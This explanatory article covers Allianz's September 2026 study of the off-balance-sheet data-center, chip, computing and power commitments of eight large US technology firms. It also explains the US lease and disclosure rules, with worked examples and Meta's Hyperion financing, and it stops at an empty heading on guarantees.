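# How Allianz Trade counted the hidden debt of US tech firms in its September 2026 AI study

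## What did Allianz publish in September 2026, and what is off-balance-sheet debt?

*The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt*, published by the German insurance group Allianz on 10 September 2026, is a study of what eight large US technology companies owe and whether lenders earn enough for the risk of lending to them. The companies are Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta (Facebook's parent), Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX. The study's four authors, Ludovic Subran, Alexander Hirt, Ziqi Ye and Maximilian Bong-Maurer, work for Allianz Investment Management, the unit that steers how the group's insurers invest their own money.

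The iceberg of the title has a visible part, the debt on the companies' balance sheets, and a submerged part, the money they have promised under signed contracts but do not yet record as debt. Press attention went mostly to the submerged part. On 11 September the Austrian credit insurer ACREDIA, which presents the study as joint work with the group's credit insurance business, Allianz Trade, put out the headline figures in *KI-Ausbau lässt verdeckte Verpflichtungen großer Tech-Konzerne...* (2026). Within a year the eight firms' off-balance-sheet commitments rose from $573 billion to about $2.6 trillion. Their long-term debt grew by 86 percent over the same period. Counting the commitments in full raises the firms' debt burden, the study's measure of what each of them owes, by nearly 150 percent on average. (A burden that is 150 percent higher is two and a half times the old one, not one and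 a half times.)

Allianz Trade published a German release, *KI-Boom auf Pump* ("AI boom on credit"), the same morning, and by the afternoon the news channel n-tv was reporting the $2.6 trillion total in *Studie* (2026). Analist.nl followed on 14 September with a Dutch account, *Verborgen AI-schuldenberg vergroot risico voor Nederlands pensioengeld* (2026). Most of this coverage should have treated the total more carefully, because Allianz's own web page on the study puts the commitments only at "more than $1 trillion" and the Dutch account attributes the $2.6 trillion to five firms instead of eight.

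### What a balance sheet records

A balance sheet lists what a company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on a single day. Whatever is left after subtracting the liabilities from the assets belongs to the shareholders. A bond is easy to record because the company has received cash, which is an asset, and must pay it back, which is a liability.

The notes follow the balance sheet and often run to dozens of pages of text and tables. They are part of the accounts, and anyone can read them. In them, the company explains how it calculated its figures and discloses items that the balance sheet omits, including large contracts it has signed for the future.

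Suppose a small firm, Larkfield Computing, has signed three contracts. It has sold a bond for $100 million. It has agreed to a ten-year lease, at $12 million a year, on a data center that the landlord is still building and will hand over in two years. It has also ordered $30 million of chips, with delivery and payment due in six months.

| Larkfield's contract | Total to pay | Where it appears today | When it reaches the balance sheet |
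|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | $100 million, plus interest | Balance sheet, as debt | Already there |
| Lease on the unfinished data center | $120 million | Notes | When the landlord hands over the building |
| Chip order | $30 million | Notes | When the chips arrive |

The only debt on Larkfield's balance sheet is the $100 million it has recognized. The firm has also promised to pay $150 million under the other two contracts, and it cannot simply drop them if it changes its mind about AI, because they are as binding as its promise to repay the bond.

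Accountants leave the $150 million off the balance sheet because nobody has yet delivered anything for it. Larkfield would owe no rent if the landlord went bankrupt with the building half finished, and nothing for the chips if the chipmaker never shipped them. Until one side does its part, the contract is an exchange of promises, which accountants usually treat as roughly cancelling out. On the day the chips arrive, Larkfield owns $30 million of chips and owes $30 million for them, and both go on the balance sheet. The lease is added when the building is ready, under an accounting rule that also sets the size of the liability.

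So a commitment of this kind tends to reach the balance sheet without anyone making a new decision. Michael Kolb, the chief executive of ACREDIA, warns that the companies' long-term contracts for data centers, energy and supplies can gradually turn into actual liabilities. Allianz expects the leases to move onto the balance sheet on a fixed schedule that runs to 2031. Johan Geeroms, who directs risk underwriting for Allianz Trade in the Benelux countries, told Analist.nl that contracts that have not started stay largely outside the regular debt figures but are firm commitments that must eventually be paid.

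To find Larkfield's total commitments, an analyst can add the amounts in the notes to the $100 million on the balance sheet. The total is then $250 million, an increase of 150 percent. Allianz did essentially the same for the eight technology firms, and it calls the added part "off-balance-sheet debt". "Off-balance-sheet commitment" is a more neutral and safer name, because people who agree on every figure in the notes can still disagree about whether a chip order is debt.

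### Hidden, but not secret

Some of the language around the study suggests that the companies have been concealing something. The headline of the Austrian release speaks of covert commitments, n-tv called them hardly visible until now, and Geeroms said that the technology giants had taken them on outside the books. The German release is a little more careful, at least in its summary, where the word "hidden" stands in quotation marks. (In its headline it does not.)

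Alphabet's data center lease commitments were "hidden" only in the sense that its reported debt did not include them, since it disclosed them in public filings. Fortune (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2025, Alphabet disclosed that it had "entered into leases primarily related to data centers that have not ...". The future payments totaled $23.9 billion and were not yet on its balance sheet. The leases would begin between 2025 and 2031 and last between one and 25 years. One quarter later, the figure was $42.6 billion, an increase of nearly $19 billion that did not change Alphabet's reported debt.

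Readers cannot find the total in the line marked "debt", and comparing firms is hard because each writes its own notes. But specialists have been reading these notes for some time. In February, more than six months before Allianz published its study, the rating agency Moody's Ratings (2026) examined the lease commitments of the five largest US hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers) and found that most were for leases yet to start. "Hidden" should therefore be read as "disclosed in the notes but missing from the headline debt figure".

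### Why an insurer counts other companies' contracts

Allianz Trade (2026) describes itself as the global leader in trade credit insurance. Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer ships goods to a customer and gives the customer 60 days to pay. If the customer goes bankrupt in the meantime, the insurer covers most of the loss. The insurer therefore has to judge the creditworthiness of many companies, and it wants to know early if a company that looks healthy on its balance sheet has already committed its future cash.

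Allianz Trade also warns about AI and borrowing in another publication, *The AI boom*, which puts "debt-fueled growth" first among four risk factors for companies involved in the boom. It distinguishes the technology giants, which can pay for much of their AI infrastructure out of operating cash flow, from smaller companies, which are at risk if cash flow falls short of projections. The September study examines the giants and describes their default risk as still remote.

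The wider Allianz group also has an interest as an investor, because insurers collect premiums years before they pay claims and put much of the money into bonds. Allianz Trade's *The (A)Iceberg Beneath* (2026) ends its summary of the study with advice on position sizing (how much of a portfolio to put into one borrower or industry) and on keeping the flexibility to change course. This is advice from one bond investor to others, and it is of little use to a supplier waiting for an invoice to be paid.

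The group also invests on the other side of this kind of contract. When a hyperscaler only rents a data center, someone else has to borrow the money for it. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes a common arrangement. A separate company acquires or develops the data center and borrows from private lenders. Several sponsors supply the company's equity, with the hyperscaler usually holding a minority stake. The hyperscaler commits to a long lease, or to a capacity agreement under which it pays to reserve computing power or electricity, and it may add guarantees. The loan is the separate company's debt, but the lenders rely on the hyperscaler's promise to pay.

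Allianz Global Investors, the group's asset manager, recommends this type of lending in *The Age of AI Disruption*. It favors selected high-yield data center projects that leading hyperscalers have fully leased under long contracts, and it looks for terms that effectively stop the tenant from leaving unless the project's debt is repaid in full. Such a lease can reassure an Allianz investor who lends to the landlord, but one who holds the tenant's own bonds has reason to count it as a competing claim on the tenant's cash.

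A seller of credit insurance may gain business when people worry about credit, but an investor that already owns technology bonds gains nothing by driving down their price. The commitments come from the companies' filings, where others can check them.

### The count serves a test of bond prices

Subran and his colleagues mainly wanted to know whether credit spreads are wide enough, though the $2.6 trillion figure made the headlines. A credit spread is the extra yearly yield, above that of a safe bond, that lenders ask for to cover the risk that the borrower will not pay. If the spread is too small, lenders earn too little for taking that risk.

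Allianz suspects that the premium for credit risk is too small because AI investment divides its gains and losses unevenly. If Larkfield's data center succeeds, its shareholders may become rich, but its bondholders get back only their $100 million with the agreed interest. If the data center stands empty, the rent is still due, and the bondholders may have to share the remaining cash with the landlord. Allianz finds that creditors of the large technology firms receive less than 1 percent a year for this risk on five-year bonds and around 2 percent on ten-year bonds. These figures make more sense as the premium for credit risk alone than as the full return on the bonds, which is how Analist.nl presents them, because Allianz Trade was expecting an official US interest rate of 3.5 percent as recently as March.

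To test the spreads, Allianz Trade fed data from financial filings and the stock market into three credit models. These models estimate how likely a firm is to default by comparing the value of its assets, and how much that value swings, with the debt it has to service. Allianz Trade can enter recognized debt alone, or add the commitments it counted in the notes, and see how far the model's implied spread moves away from the market spread.

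It also explains why the press releases warn more of falling bond prices than of bankruptcies. If a company's existing bonds pay 5 percent and investors start demanding 6 percent, the old bonds lose value at once, even if the company makes every payment on time. ACREDIA names this repricing, rather than near-term default, as the central danger for investors.

### What the public summary and the releases leave out

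The widely reported $2.6 trillion figure comes with little explanation. The public summary and the press releases say it consists mainly of leases on data centers not yet in use, along with long-term agreements for AI computing and power. The Dutch account adds chips and cloud infrastructure, and mentions capacity that will become available only between 2027 and 2031. None of these sources shows how much each kind of contract contributes, includes a table of commitments by firm, or lists the filings behind the totals. Which filings were used matters because commitments can grow quickly, as Alphabet's did between two quarterly reports.

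The averaging method is also unexplained. "Nearly 150 percent on average" could be the mean of eight separate percentages or one percentage for all eight firms combined. If it is the mean, a firm with hardly any debt could raise it considerably.

The summary and the releases also do not specify whether the total is a plain sum of future payments or their present value, which is what those payments are worth today after discounting at an interest rate. The difference is large for long leases. Larkfield's ten rent payments add up to $120 million. If the first is due three years from now and the rest follow annually, they are worth about $84 million today at a 5 percent discount rate. Under the same contracts, Larkfield's debt burden would then be 114 percent higher than its balance sheet shows, rather than 150 percent higher.

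## Why do signed data-center leases stay off the balance sheet?

Under the US lease standard, ASC 842, a lease like Larkfield's stays off the balance sheet until the landlord hands over the building. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, meant the standard to make leases more visible. Tenants could previously keep many leases off the balance sheet for their whole life, but the standard brought most of them onto it (Deloitte, *FASB’s New Standard Brings Most Leases Onto the Balance Sheet*). The exceptions are very short leases and leases that have not started. The delay between signing and moving in matters little for a shop or an office, which a tenant can usually occupy soon after signing, but a data center can take years to build.

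### From signature to handover

A lease becomes enforceable at inception, when the parties agree the terms, but the landlord makes the asset available later, at commencement. Between the two dates, the tenant records neither an asset nor a liability, according to Deloitte's *8.4 Recognition and Measurement*, a guide to this part of the standard. The tenant must still disclose information about any lease not yet commenced that creates significant rights and obligations. These disclosures often give one undiscounted sum with a range of start dates and lease lengths, as Alphabet's do, so an outsider cannot tell how much rent is due each year.

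A company records a lease when the landlord conveys the right to use the asset, regardless of when rent begins, according to the accounting firm EY (2024). In one of Deloitte's examples, a retailer's contract starts on 30 June, but the landlord lets the retailer in on 1 March to fit out the shop, so the retailer has to record the lease on 1 March. By the same logic, a hyperscaler that moves into a finished hall to install servers records the lease at that point, even if the first rent is months away. One agreement can also cover several buildings with different commencement dates, so a large campus may be added to the balance sheet in stages.

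When the lease commences, the tenant records a lease liability and a right-of-use asset. The liability is the present value of the remaining rent. The asset, which represents the right to occupy the building, equals the liability plus any prepaid rent and the costs of arranging the lease, minus any incentives from the landlord. The lease raises the company's liabilities, but shareholders' equity hardly changes because the two entries are nearly equal.

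If a lease will cost the tenant more than it is worth, perhaps because demand for computing has collapsed, the tenant must consider even before the handover whether the general rules on contingencies require it to record a loss. Deloitte notes that the FASB's lease standard does not specify exactly when those rules apply, and tells firms to consult their accounting advisers.

### A 15-year lease in numbers

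Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease in 2026 at $1 billion a year. The landlord will hand over the data center at the start of 2028, and rent is due at the end of each year. The rent totals $15 billion before discounting.

At a discount rate of 5 percent, the first payment is worth $1 billion ÷ 1.05, or $952 million, on the day of the handover. The fifteenth is worth $1 billion ÷ 1.05¹⁵, or $481 million. All 15 payments together are worth $1 billion × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.05, or $10.38 billion.

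| Date | Disclosed as a lease not yet commenced | Liability on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, after signing | $15 billion | $0 |
| End of 2027, building nearly finished | $15 billion | $0 |
| Start of 2028, handover | $0 | $10.38 billion |
| End of 2028, after the first rent | $0 | $9.90 billion |

The $4.62 billion difference is interest, which the company will recognize over the life of the lease. The size of the liability depends on the discount rate. It would be $11.12 billion at 4 percent and $9.71 billion at 6 percent. The tenant uses the rate implicit in the lease if it can readily determine it, and otherwise its own borrowing rate, based on the information available when the lease commences. Readers of the notes in 2026 therefore can't know the exact liability that will appear in 2028. If a company uses its own borrowing rate and lenders consider it riskier by then,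 the rate will be higher and the recorded liability smaller for the same rent.

The standard also divides leases into operating and finance leases. A lease is a finance lease if it resembles buying the asset on credit, for instance because it covers most of the asset's useful life. The opening liability is the same for both, but the yearly cost differs. Under an operating lease, the company in the example reports a cost of $1 billion every year. Under a finance lease, it reports interest and amortization of the asset separately, which total $1.21 billion in the first year and $0.74 billion in the last.

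US companies generally leave operating lease liabilities out of the figure they call debt, although these liabilities are on the balance sheet. An operating lease can therefore start, and appear on the balance sheet, without increasing reported debt.

### How much had not yet started

*Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) reports that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed to $969 billion in undiscounted future lease payments at the end of 2025. Of this, $307 billion was for leases already running and $662 billion was for leases that had not yet started.

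Commitments under leases that had not yet started stood at $71 billion at the end of 2022, $152 billion in 2023 and $231 billion in 2024, then nearly tripled in 2025. Payments under leases already under way grew by less than a third that year, from $234 billion to $307 billion, so the balance sheets poorly reflected how fast the companies were signing new leases.

Moody's also compares the $662 billion with the companies' adjusted debt, its own measure, which includes the leases already on the balance sheet, both operating and finance. The leases not yet commenced equal 113 percent of it. This overstates how much adjusted debt will rise, because the $662 billion is undiscounted and lease liabilities are not, and Moody's expects the eventual percentage to be lower. If every lease shrank in the same proportion as the 15-year example at 5 percent, 113 percent would become about 78 percent. (The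 true figure depends on a mix of lease lengths that the companies do not publish in detail.)

David Gonzales, one of the two analysts who wrote the report, denies that the companies have dodged anything. In Lichtenberg's *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (2026), he says that they "have not yet received the services to trigger this liability", but that they will receive them. This seems right for the $662 billion. But his report also describes payments that may never appear on the balance sheet in full, even after the tenant has moved in.

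### How the liability can stay small after the start

US data-center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. According to Moody's, AI is now pushing hyperscalers towards shorter initial terms with options to renew, because the main computing equipment lasts only four to six years. A tenant that renews will probably also have to buy a new generation of chips, and it may not want to commit to that years before the building is finished.

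The lease liability covers the period the tenant cannot cancel, plus any renewal it is "reasonably certain" to take up, which Moody's reads as a probability above 70 percent. Suppose the company in the example had instead signed for five years, with two options to extend by five years each. It could still occupy the building for 15 years at the same rent. But if it is not reasonably certain to renew, it reports $5 billion instead of $15 billion in the notes before the handover, and its opening liability is $4.33 billion instead of $10.38 billion.

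A landlord cannot easily borrow against a huge, specialized building whose tenant may leave after five years. So the tenant often adds a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the shortfall if the building is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends. A company usually records a financial guarantee at fair value as soon as it gives one. But for a residual value guarantee inside a lease, US rules require a liability only for a payment that is probable, and a payment falls due only if the tenant leaves and the building is worth less than the agreed sum.

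Suppose a company thinks it is 60 percent likely to renew its lease. That is too low to count the extra rent, and a 40 percent chance of leaving is too low to make a payout probable, so the company records neither. Yet it will have to pay one or the other unless it leaves and the building has held its value. Both omissions follow the rules, and Moody's accepts that companies can reasonably take this view. Moody's says it may add to its own figure for a company's debt where it thinks the recorded liability is too low.

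### Meta's Hyperion data center

The best-known case is Hyperion, the campus Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. As Meta (2025) announced that October, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent of the joint venture that develops it and Meta owns 20 percent. They agreed to share development costs of about $27 billion. (Meta has since raised its investment in the campus to more than $50 billion, according to the headline of Deutscher's *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (2026).)

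Meta will rent the whole campus under operating leases with an initial term of four years, but the bonds that finance the campus run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). Lenders would not ordinarily lend for 24 years against a four-year lease. Meta's residual value guarantee made them willing to do so, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits it with setting off a bidding war among them. The rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+, reflecting Meta's backing, Fortune (2025) reported, although they yielded 6.58 percent at issue, closer to what riskier "junk" borrowers pay.

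In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta puts its maximum possible loss from the venture at $45.99 billion.

| Part of Meta's maximum exposure | Amount | On Meta's balance sheet on 31 March 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Its 20 percent stake | $2.37 billion | Yes, as an asset |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion | No; the leases start in 2029 |
| Residual value guarantee, at its highest | About $28 billion | No; Meta judges a payout not probable |
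| Money it has still to put in | About $3 billion (the remainder) | No |

Meta would owe the maximum only if the campus became worthless while the guarantee was at its highest. The agreed sum falls over time, and Meta pays only the amount by which it exceeds the campus's value when Meta leaves. If the sum had fallen to $25 billion by then, Meta would owe $10 billion if the campus were worth $15 billion, and nothing if it were worth $26 billion.

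When the leases start in 2029, Meta will record a liability for the four years of rent in the initial term. At a 5 percent discount rate, with equal payments at the end of each year, that liability is about $10.9 billion. Meta can extend the leases to 20 years in total, and the same rent over 20 years would have a present value of about $38 billion. Meta does not disclose the rent for the later years, so the difference between the two figures is only a rough estimate of what the liability leaves out.

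A different rule keeps the venture's borrowing off Meta's balance sheet. Meta would have to include the whole venture in its accounts if it had both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the venture's economic performance and a significant share of the gains or losses. Meta manages the construction and will manage the property, but it judged that the most important decisions are about finding other tenants for the campus or selling buildings, and that it does not control those decisions.

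Reasonable accountants could differ on this judgment. The trade publication IFR (2026) reported that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted it but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for the hardest judgments in an audit. The IFR columnist thinks leaving the debt out is hard to reconcile with the bondholders' belief that they were taking largely Meta's risk.

Meta used the same design in July 2026 for a campus in El Paso, Texas, this time with BlackRock as the 80 percent owner. The terms in Meta (2026) show why lenders can accept four-year leases. Meta has four options to extend, for a possible total of 20 years, so it can leave after year 4, 8, 12 or 16. The guarantee covers the first 16 years, so Meta may have to make up a fall in the building's value whenever it leaves early. The guarantee starts at about $13 billion, slightly more than the $12.5 billion of debt in the deal. The Hyperion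 guarantee also starts slightly above the debt, at $28 billion compared with a $27.3 billion bond.

The short leases give Meta flexibility, as the company says. If it no longer needs a campus that others want, it can leave without paying for the remaining years. Adding 20 years of rent to the full guarantee would overstate what Meta could have to pay, since it cannot both stay to the end and pay for leaving early. But Meta will probably end up paying more than the four years of rent, which are all that a count of leases not yet commenced would include.

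Some new leases are structured differently. In July 2026 Meta also signed about $68 billion of data-center leases that run for 18 to 20 years, according to btw.media. These should add large liabilities to its balance sheet when they start in 2027 and 2028.

### The schedule to 2031

Allianz tells investors to watch the fixed schedule on which it expects leases to become recognized debt. The schedule ends in 2031, which matches the end date in Alphabet's notes but is too early for Meta. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts, lists leases starting as late as 2036. The range of start dates was the same at the end of June, when the leases' total had reached $279 billion. Meta does not disclose how much of that total is for leases starting after 2031, and it may be a small part.

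"Fixed" is also too strong. The lease commences only when the landlord makes the building available, so if construction runs a year late, the tenant usually records the liability a year late too. The amount is not settled until the tenant chooses a discount rate at commencement. Many of the new liabilities will count as recognized debt only for analysts who, like Moody's, treat operating leases as debt.

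Allianz's schedule leaves out renewals and guarantees because they reach the balance sheet only when a company revises its judgment of what is likely. The initial leases at Hyperion expire in 2033, two years after the schedule ends.

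## Which purchase, computing and electricity contracts are counted?

Allianz counts more than leases, but how much more depends on which account of the study one reads.

| | Allianz's summary | ACREDIA's release | Analist.nl's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Leases not yet started | Named, but not whether rented or built | Leases not yet started |
| Computing | Long-term computing agreements | "AI infrastructure" | Cloud infrastructure |
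| Electricity | Long-term power agreements | Energy supply | Energy contracts |
| Chips and other supplies | Not named | Supply contracts | Chips |
| Guarantees, joint-venture funding | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Total | More than $1 trillion | About $2.6 trillion | Almost $2.6 trillion |

Leases alone are enough to reach the smaller total. Five of the eight firms had signed about $1.09 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). To reach the larger total of $2.6 trillion, Allianz must have added roughly $1.5 trillion of other contracts. Most of that is probably hardware, because Alphabet (2026) alone discloses $707 billion of purchase commitments and says the significant majority are for long-term supply. The larger total therefore very likely includes chip orders, though Allianz's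 summary does not name them.

Allianz uses the phrase "recognizing leases – equivalent to 150% of debt" when it tests how much extra debt would move credit spreads, and Allianz Trade repeats the phrase on its own page. Read literally, the phrase means that leases alone produce the 150 percent increase, without the chip and electricity contracts.

Analist.nl gives dates of 2027 to 2031 for the new capacity, which may apply only to the data centers. They cannot apply to every contract, because Amazon's 2025 accounts show that it expected to pay nearly a quarter of its unconditional purchase obligations in 2026, and Alphabet has energy contracts that run to 2054.

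### Orders for chips, memory and servers

The simplest purchase commitment is an order for a stated number of servers at a stated price. Large buyers also sign multi-year supply agreements that reserve part of a manufacturer's future output and commit the buyer to a minimum purchase. Most of Alphabet's commitments are supply agreements like these. Alphabet says they secure future production capacity for technical infrastructure and inventory components, and it expects to have generally fulfilled them by 2030.

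The buyer usually pays on delivery or soon after. If the manufacturer requires part of the price in advance, the buyer immediately records that payment on its balance sheet as an asset, because it has yet to receive the goods. When the goods arrive, the buyer records the unpaid remainder as a liability, which it removes once it pays the bill. The cost reduces profit later, as depreciation over the years the servers are in use.

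A chip order therefore appears among a company's liabilities only briefly. Alphabet's unpaid bills for property and equipment were $16.2 billion at the end of June, up from $8.9 billion six months earlier but still tiny compared with its commitments. A lease liability stays on the balance sheet until the lease ends, whereas a chip order creates lasting debt only if the company borrows to pay for the chips.

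Some contracts bind the buyer much more firmly than others. A company can often cancel a routine order before the supplier starts work on it, perhaps for a fee, while a long-term supply agreement may not let the company leave until it has paid the minimum. Even then, the two sides can agree to change the terms, and Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*, an account of an analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley, notes that firms could in theory renegotiate their commitments.

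Buyers could renegotiate most easily when demand is strong, which is when they would least need to. If other customers are waiting for memory chips, a manufacturer loses little by releasing one buyer. In a slump, many buyers would want to leave at once, and the manufacturer would have a strong reason to hold them to their contracts. The Morgan Stanley analysts add that suppliers can borrow against such commitments to build capacity before the buyer has paid anything. A supplier that has borrowed this way needs the buyer's money to repay its lenders.

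Adding up the orders of Allianz's eight companies overstates what they together owe to the rest of the world, because the group includes both Nvidia and some of its largest customers. Suppose Microsoft orders $30 million of chips from Nvidia, which then orders $10 million of memory to make them. The two commitments add up to $40 million, but only $10 million is owed to a supplier outside the group. It is still correct to count the $30 million when judging Microsoft's credit and the $10 million when judging Nvidia's, since each must pay its own supplier.

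### Agreements for computing capacity

Contracts for computing capacity usually run for several years. The customer normally starts paying when the provider makes the machines available, and then pays at least a minimum amount whether or not it uses them. The customer may be able to leave if the provider delivers late or fails to meet agreed standards. If it leaves because demand has fallen, it could owe most of the remaining payments.

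Whether such a contract ever appears on the balance sheet depends on who controls the machines. US accounting rules treat a contract as a lease if it gives the customer control of identified equipment for a period of time. If the provider can move the customer's work to other machines and would benefit from doing so, the contract is generally a service contract.

Suppose Larkfield, the firm in the earlier example, agrees to pay $20 million a year for five years of computing, or $100 million in total. If it controls a particular hall of servers, it records a liability of about $87 million when the service starts, at a 5 percent discount rate. If it is only buying processing time, it records an expense of $20 million a year, and its balance sheet shows at most the latest unpaid bill.

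Long leases eventually appear on the balance sheet as liabilities, and hardware purchases do so briefly, but a service contract may run its full term without a substantial liability ever being recorded. According to the BIS paper, a hyperscaler that rents capacity replaces upfront investment in its accounts with several years of operating expenses. The usual account, in which all these commitments eventually become liabilities, is therefore somewhat misleading. Axios, for example, expects the obligations to start appearing on official balance sheets at some point.

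US rules let a tenant keep a short-term lease, one of 12 months or less, off its balance sheet and expense the rent. In June Alphabet signed such a lease, due to start in the third quarter of 2026, with a non-cancelable commitment of about $5.8 billion. Alphabet reports this commitment separately from its $85.2 billion of leases not yet commenced, so a count that includes only the larger figure omits it.

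### Electricity contracts

A data center needs power for decades, and the company that runs it often wants to fix the price or help a new plant get built. In a power purchase agreement, the company promises to buy electricity from a given plant or supplier. It normally pays as the power arrives, but under a take-or-pay contract it also pays for any part of the agreed minimum it doesn't take.

Alphabet's energy agreements last between two and 26 years. The company says they generally include "take-or-pay provisions for minimum quantities of energy supply and substantive ...". Alphabet can therefore leave some of these agreements early if it pays the fee.

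Suppose Larkfield agrees to take at least 500,000 megawatt-hours a year for ten years at $60 each. The minimum bill is $30 million a year, or $300 million in all. If a data center closes and Larkfield uses only 350,000 megawatt-hours, it still pays the $30 million. But if the contract lets it leave at any time for $90 million, it could argue that it has irrevocably promised only $90 million. If it had instead agreed to buy whatever a wind farm generates, with no minimum, it might disclose nothing.

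When a contract has variable terms, Amazon's accounts include only any minimum quantities or prices, or termination penalties. They leave out energy agreements that depend on actual generation and set no fixed or minimum volume. The reported sum is therefore a minimum for such contracts, and Amazon may pay far more for electricity than its notes show.

The buyer usually expenses electricity as it uses it. The main exceptions are contracts that count as leases or derivatives. A contract that gives the buyer control of a particular plant can count as a lease, but this may add little to reported debt, because rent that depends entirely on the plant's output usually stays out of the lease liability. A derivative is an agreement whose value depends on a market price. A company records it on the balance sheet at its estimated market value, long before paying or receiving most of the money.

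### Why a variable electricity price is hard to value

Some companies sign "virtual" power purchase agreements, under which they receive no electricity from the power plant and still buy their own from the grid. The plant's owner sells its power on the local market, and the owner and the company settle the difference between the market price and a fixed price.

Suppose the fixed price is $50 per megawatt-hour, and the plant is a wind farm expected to generate 1 million megawatt-hours a year for 15 years. If the market price is $40 one year, the company pays the owner $10 million, and if it is $60, the owner pays the company $10 million. If the market price is expected to average $50, the contract is worth roughly nothing to either side, though an analyst could multiply the fixed price by the expected output and describe it as a $750 million commitment.

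A small change in the forecast price can greatly change the contract's value. If the expected price falls to $45 for the whole period, the company should expect to pay $5 million a year, which makes the contract a liability of about $52 million at a 5 percent discount rate. If the expected price rises to $55 instead, the contract becomes an asset of the same size.

Nobody has a reliable electricity price for 15 years ahead. Prices in traded contracts are typically a good guide for only the first few years, after which companies rely on models of fuel costs, new plants and the local grid. They must also forecast the weather, because in strong wind all the wind farms in an area generate at once and the price tends to fall. A wind farm therefore earns less per megawatt-hour than the average market price, and an analyst who uses the average will value the contract too favorably for the company.

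The resulting gains can be large enough to show up in a hyperscaler's results. VectorShift's notes on Amazon's second-quarter 2026 results report roughly $1.2 billion of one-time benefits from tariff refunds and a gain on an energy contract that counts as a derivative. Counting electricity contracts at the full sum of their future payments treats them all as burdens, including those that have become valuable.

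Companies can also secure power by buying the supplier. In March, Alphabet bought Intersect, a renewable energy developer, for $5.9 billion and recorded about $5.1 billion of property and $1.2 billion of debt. If it had signed long-term contracts with Intersect instead, much less would probably have appeared on its balance sheet.

### Construction contracts

Allianz does not list construction contracts separately in its summary. ACREDIA mentions commitments for data centers, which could include construction contracts but may refer only to leases.

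A company that builds its own data center typically promises to pay a contractor in stages as the work progresses. It can often cancel the contract if it pays for the work already done, the materials already ordered and the contractor's costs of leaving the site. The cost of cancelling therefore changes from month to month, and early in construction it may be well below the remaining contract price.

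Each completed stage of a building adds to the company's assets and unpaid bills, and depreciation begins when the building is ready for use. Alphabet had $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of June, up from $78.6 billion at the end of 2025. The contracts for that work are only partly off the balance sheet, so an analyst has to count just the stages the contractor has not yet completed.

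These contracts are easy to put in the wrong category. Amazon includes agreements to acquire property and equipment in its unconditional purchase obligations, but it lists payments on buildings that landlords are constructing to its order under "other commitments". That line also includes the estimated cost of dismantling assets and some liabilities for digital media. An analyst who counted only the lease and purchase lines would miss the building payments, but adding all of "other commitments" would bring in items that are already liabilities.

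### What US rules require companies to disclose

The main accounting rule is ASC 440, the part of US accounting standards that deals with commitments. It defines an unconditional purchase obligation as a promise to pay fixed or minimum amounts for goods or services in the future. A company must disclose one that is not on its balance sheet if the contract meets three conditions:

- The buyer cannot cancel it, or could do so only in unlikely circumstances, with the other side's consent or by paying a penalty so large that it will almost certainly continue.
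- The parties negotiated it as part of financing the facilities that will provide the goods or services, or related costs.
- It has more than one year left to run.

The company then gives the fixed and determinable amount, in total and for each of the next five years, and describes any variable part. It does not have to discount the payments to present value, though the standard encourages it to disclose the interest involved.

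The second condition leaves much to judgment. If a memory manufacturer builds a factory with money borrowed against an order from Alphabet, the order looks like part of the financing. If the manufacturer pays for the factory from its own profits, the contract fails the test, even though Alphabet may owe just as much. ASC 440 also requires companies to disclose commitments to acquire plant, which would cover many orders for servers, but it sets no standard way to add them up.

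Listed companies must also follow the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The SEC used to make most of them publish a table of contractual obligations, which included every legally binding purchase agreement that fixed the significant terms. It dropped the table in reforms adopted in November 2020. Companies now have to describe their material cash requirements from known contracts and other obligations, including when and why they will need the money. Managers decide what is material and how to present it. In quarterly reports, companies need only discuss material changes since the end of the last financial year.

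The old table also had faults, but it gave analysts the same starting point for each company. To get a total for mid-2026, analysts now have to work from notes that the companies prepared using different principles.

### Why the disclosed totals are not alike

Alphabet and Amazon both report large purchase commitments, but the two figures cover different things.

| | Alphabet, 30 June 2026 | Amazon, 31 December 2025 |
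|---|---|---|
| Time left on the contract | More than one year | No minimum stated |
| Orders that can be cancelled | Includes only "fixed or guaranteed" amounts | Leaves out open orders that are generally cancellable |
| Electricity | Energy agreements, generally with take-or-pay minimums | Minimum amounts or termination penalties; nothing for output-based contracts without a minimum |
| Items with little connection to AI | Content licenses | Digital media and software licenses |
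| Payments by year | Not given; most contracts end by 2030 | Given for each year to 2030, then as one sum |

Larkfield's $30 million chip order, due in six months, would be left out of a total under Alphabet's method but could be included under Amazon's, provided Larkfield could not cancel it. Adding Alphabet's and Amazon's figures therefore gives a total with no clear definition.

In its annual report for the year to June 2024, Microsoft included both open purchase orders and take-or-pay contracts in its purchase commitments, and listed construction commitments separately. A company that uses this wider definition will look more heavily committed than one that leaves out cancellable orders, even if their suppliers have given them the same terms.

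The "total commitments" in Amazon's table come to about $440 billion, but $240 billion of this is for bonds, leases already running and similar financing, including future interest. Most of the principal is already on the balance sheet, so adding the full $440 billion to Amazon's reported debt would count that principal twice.

### Guarantees and promises to fund other companies

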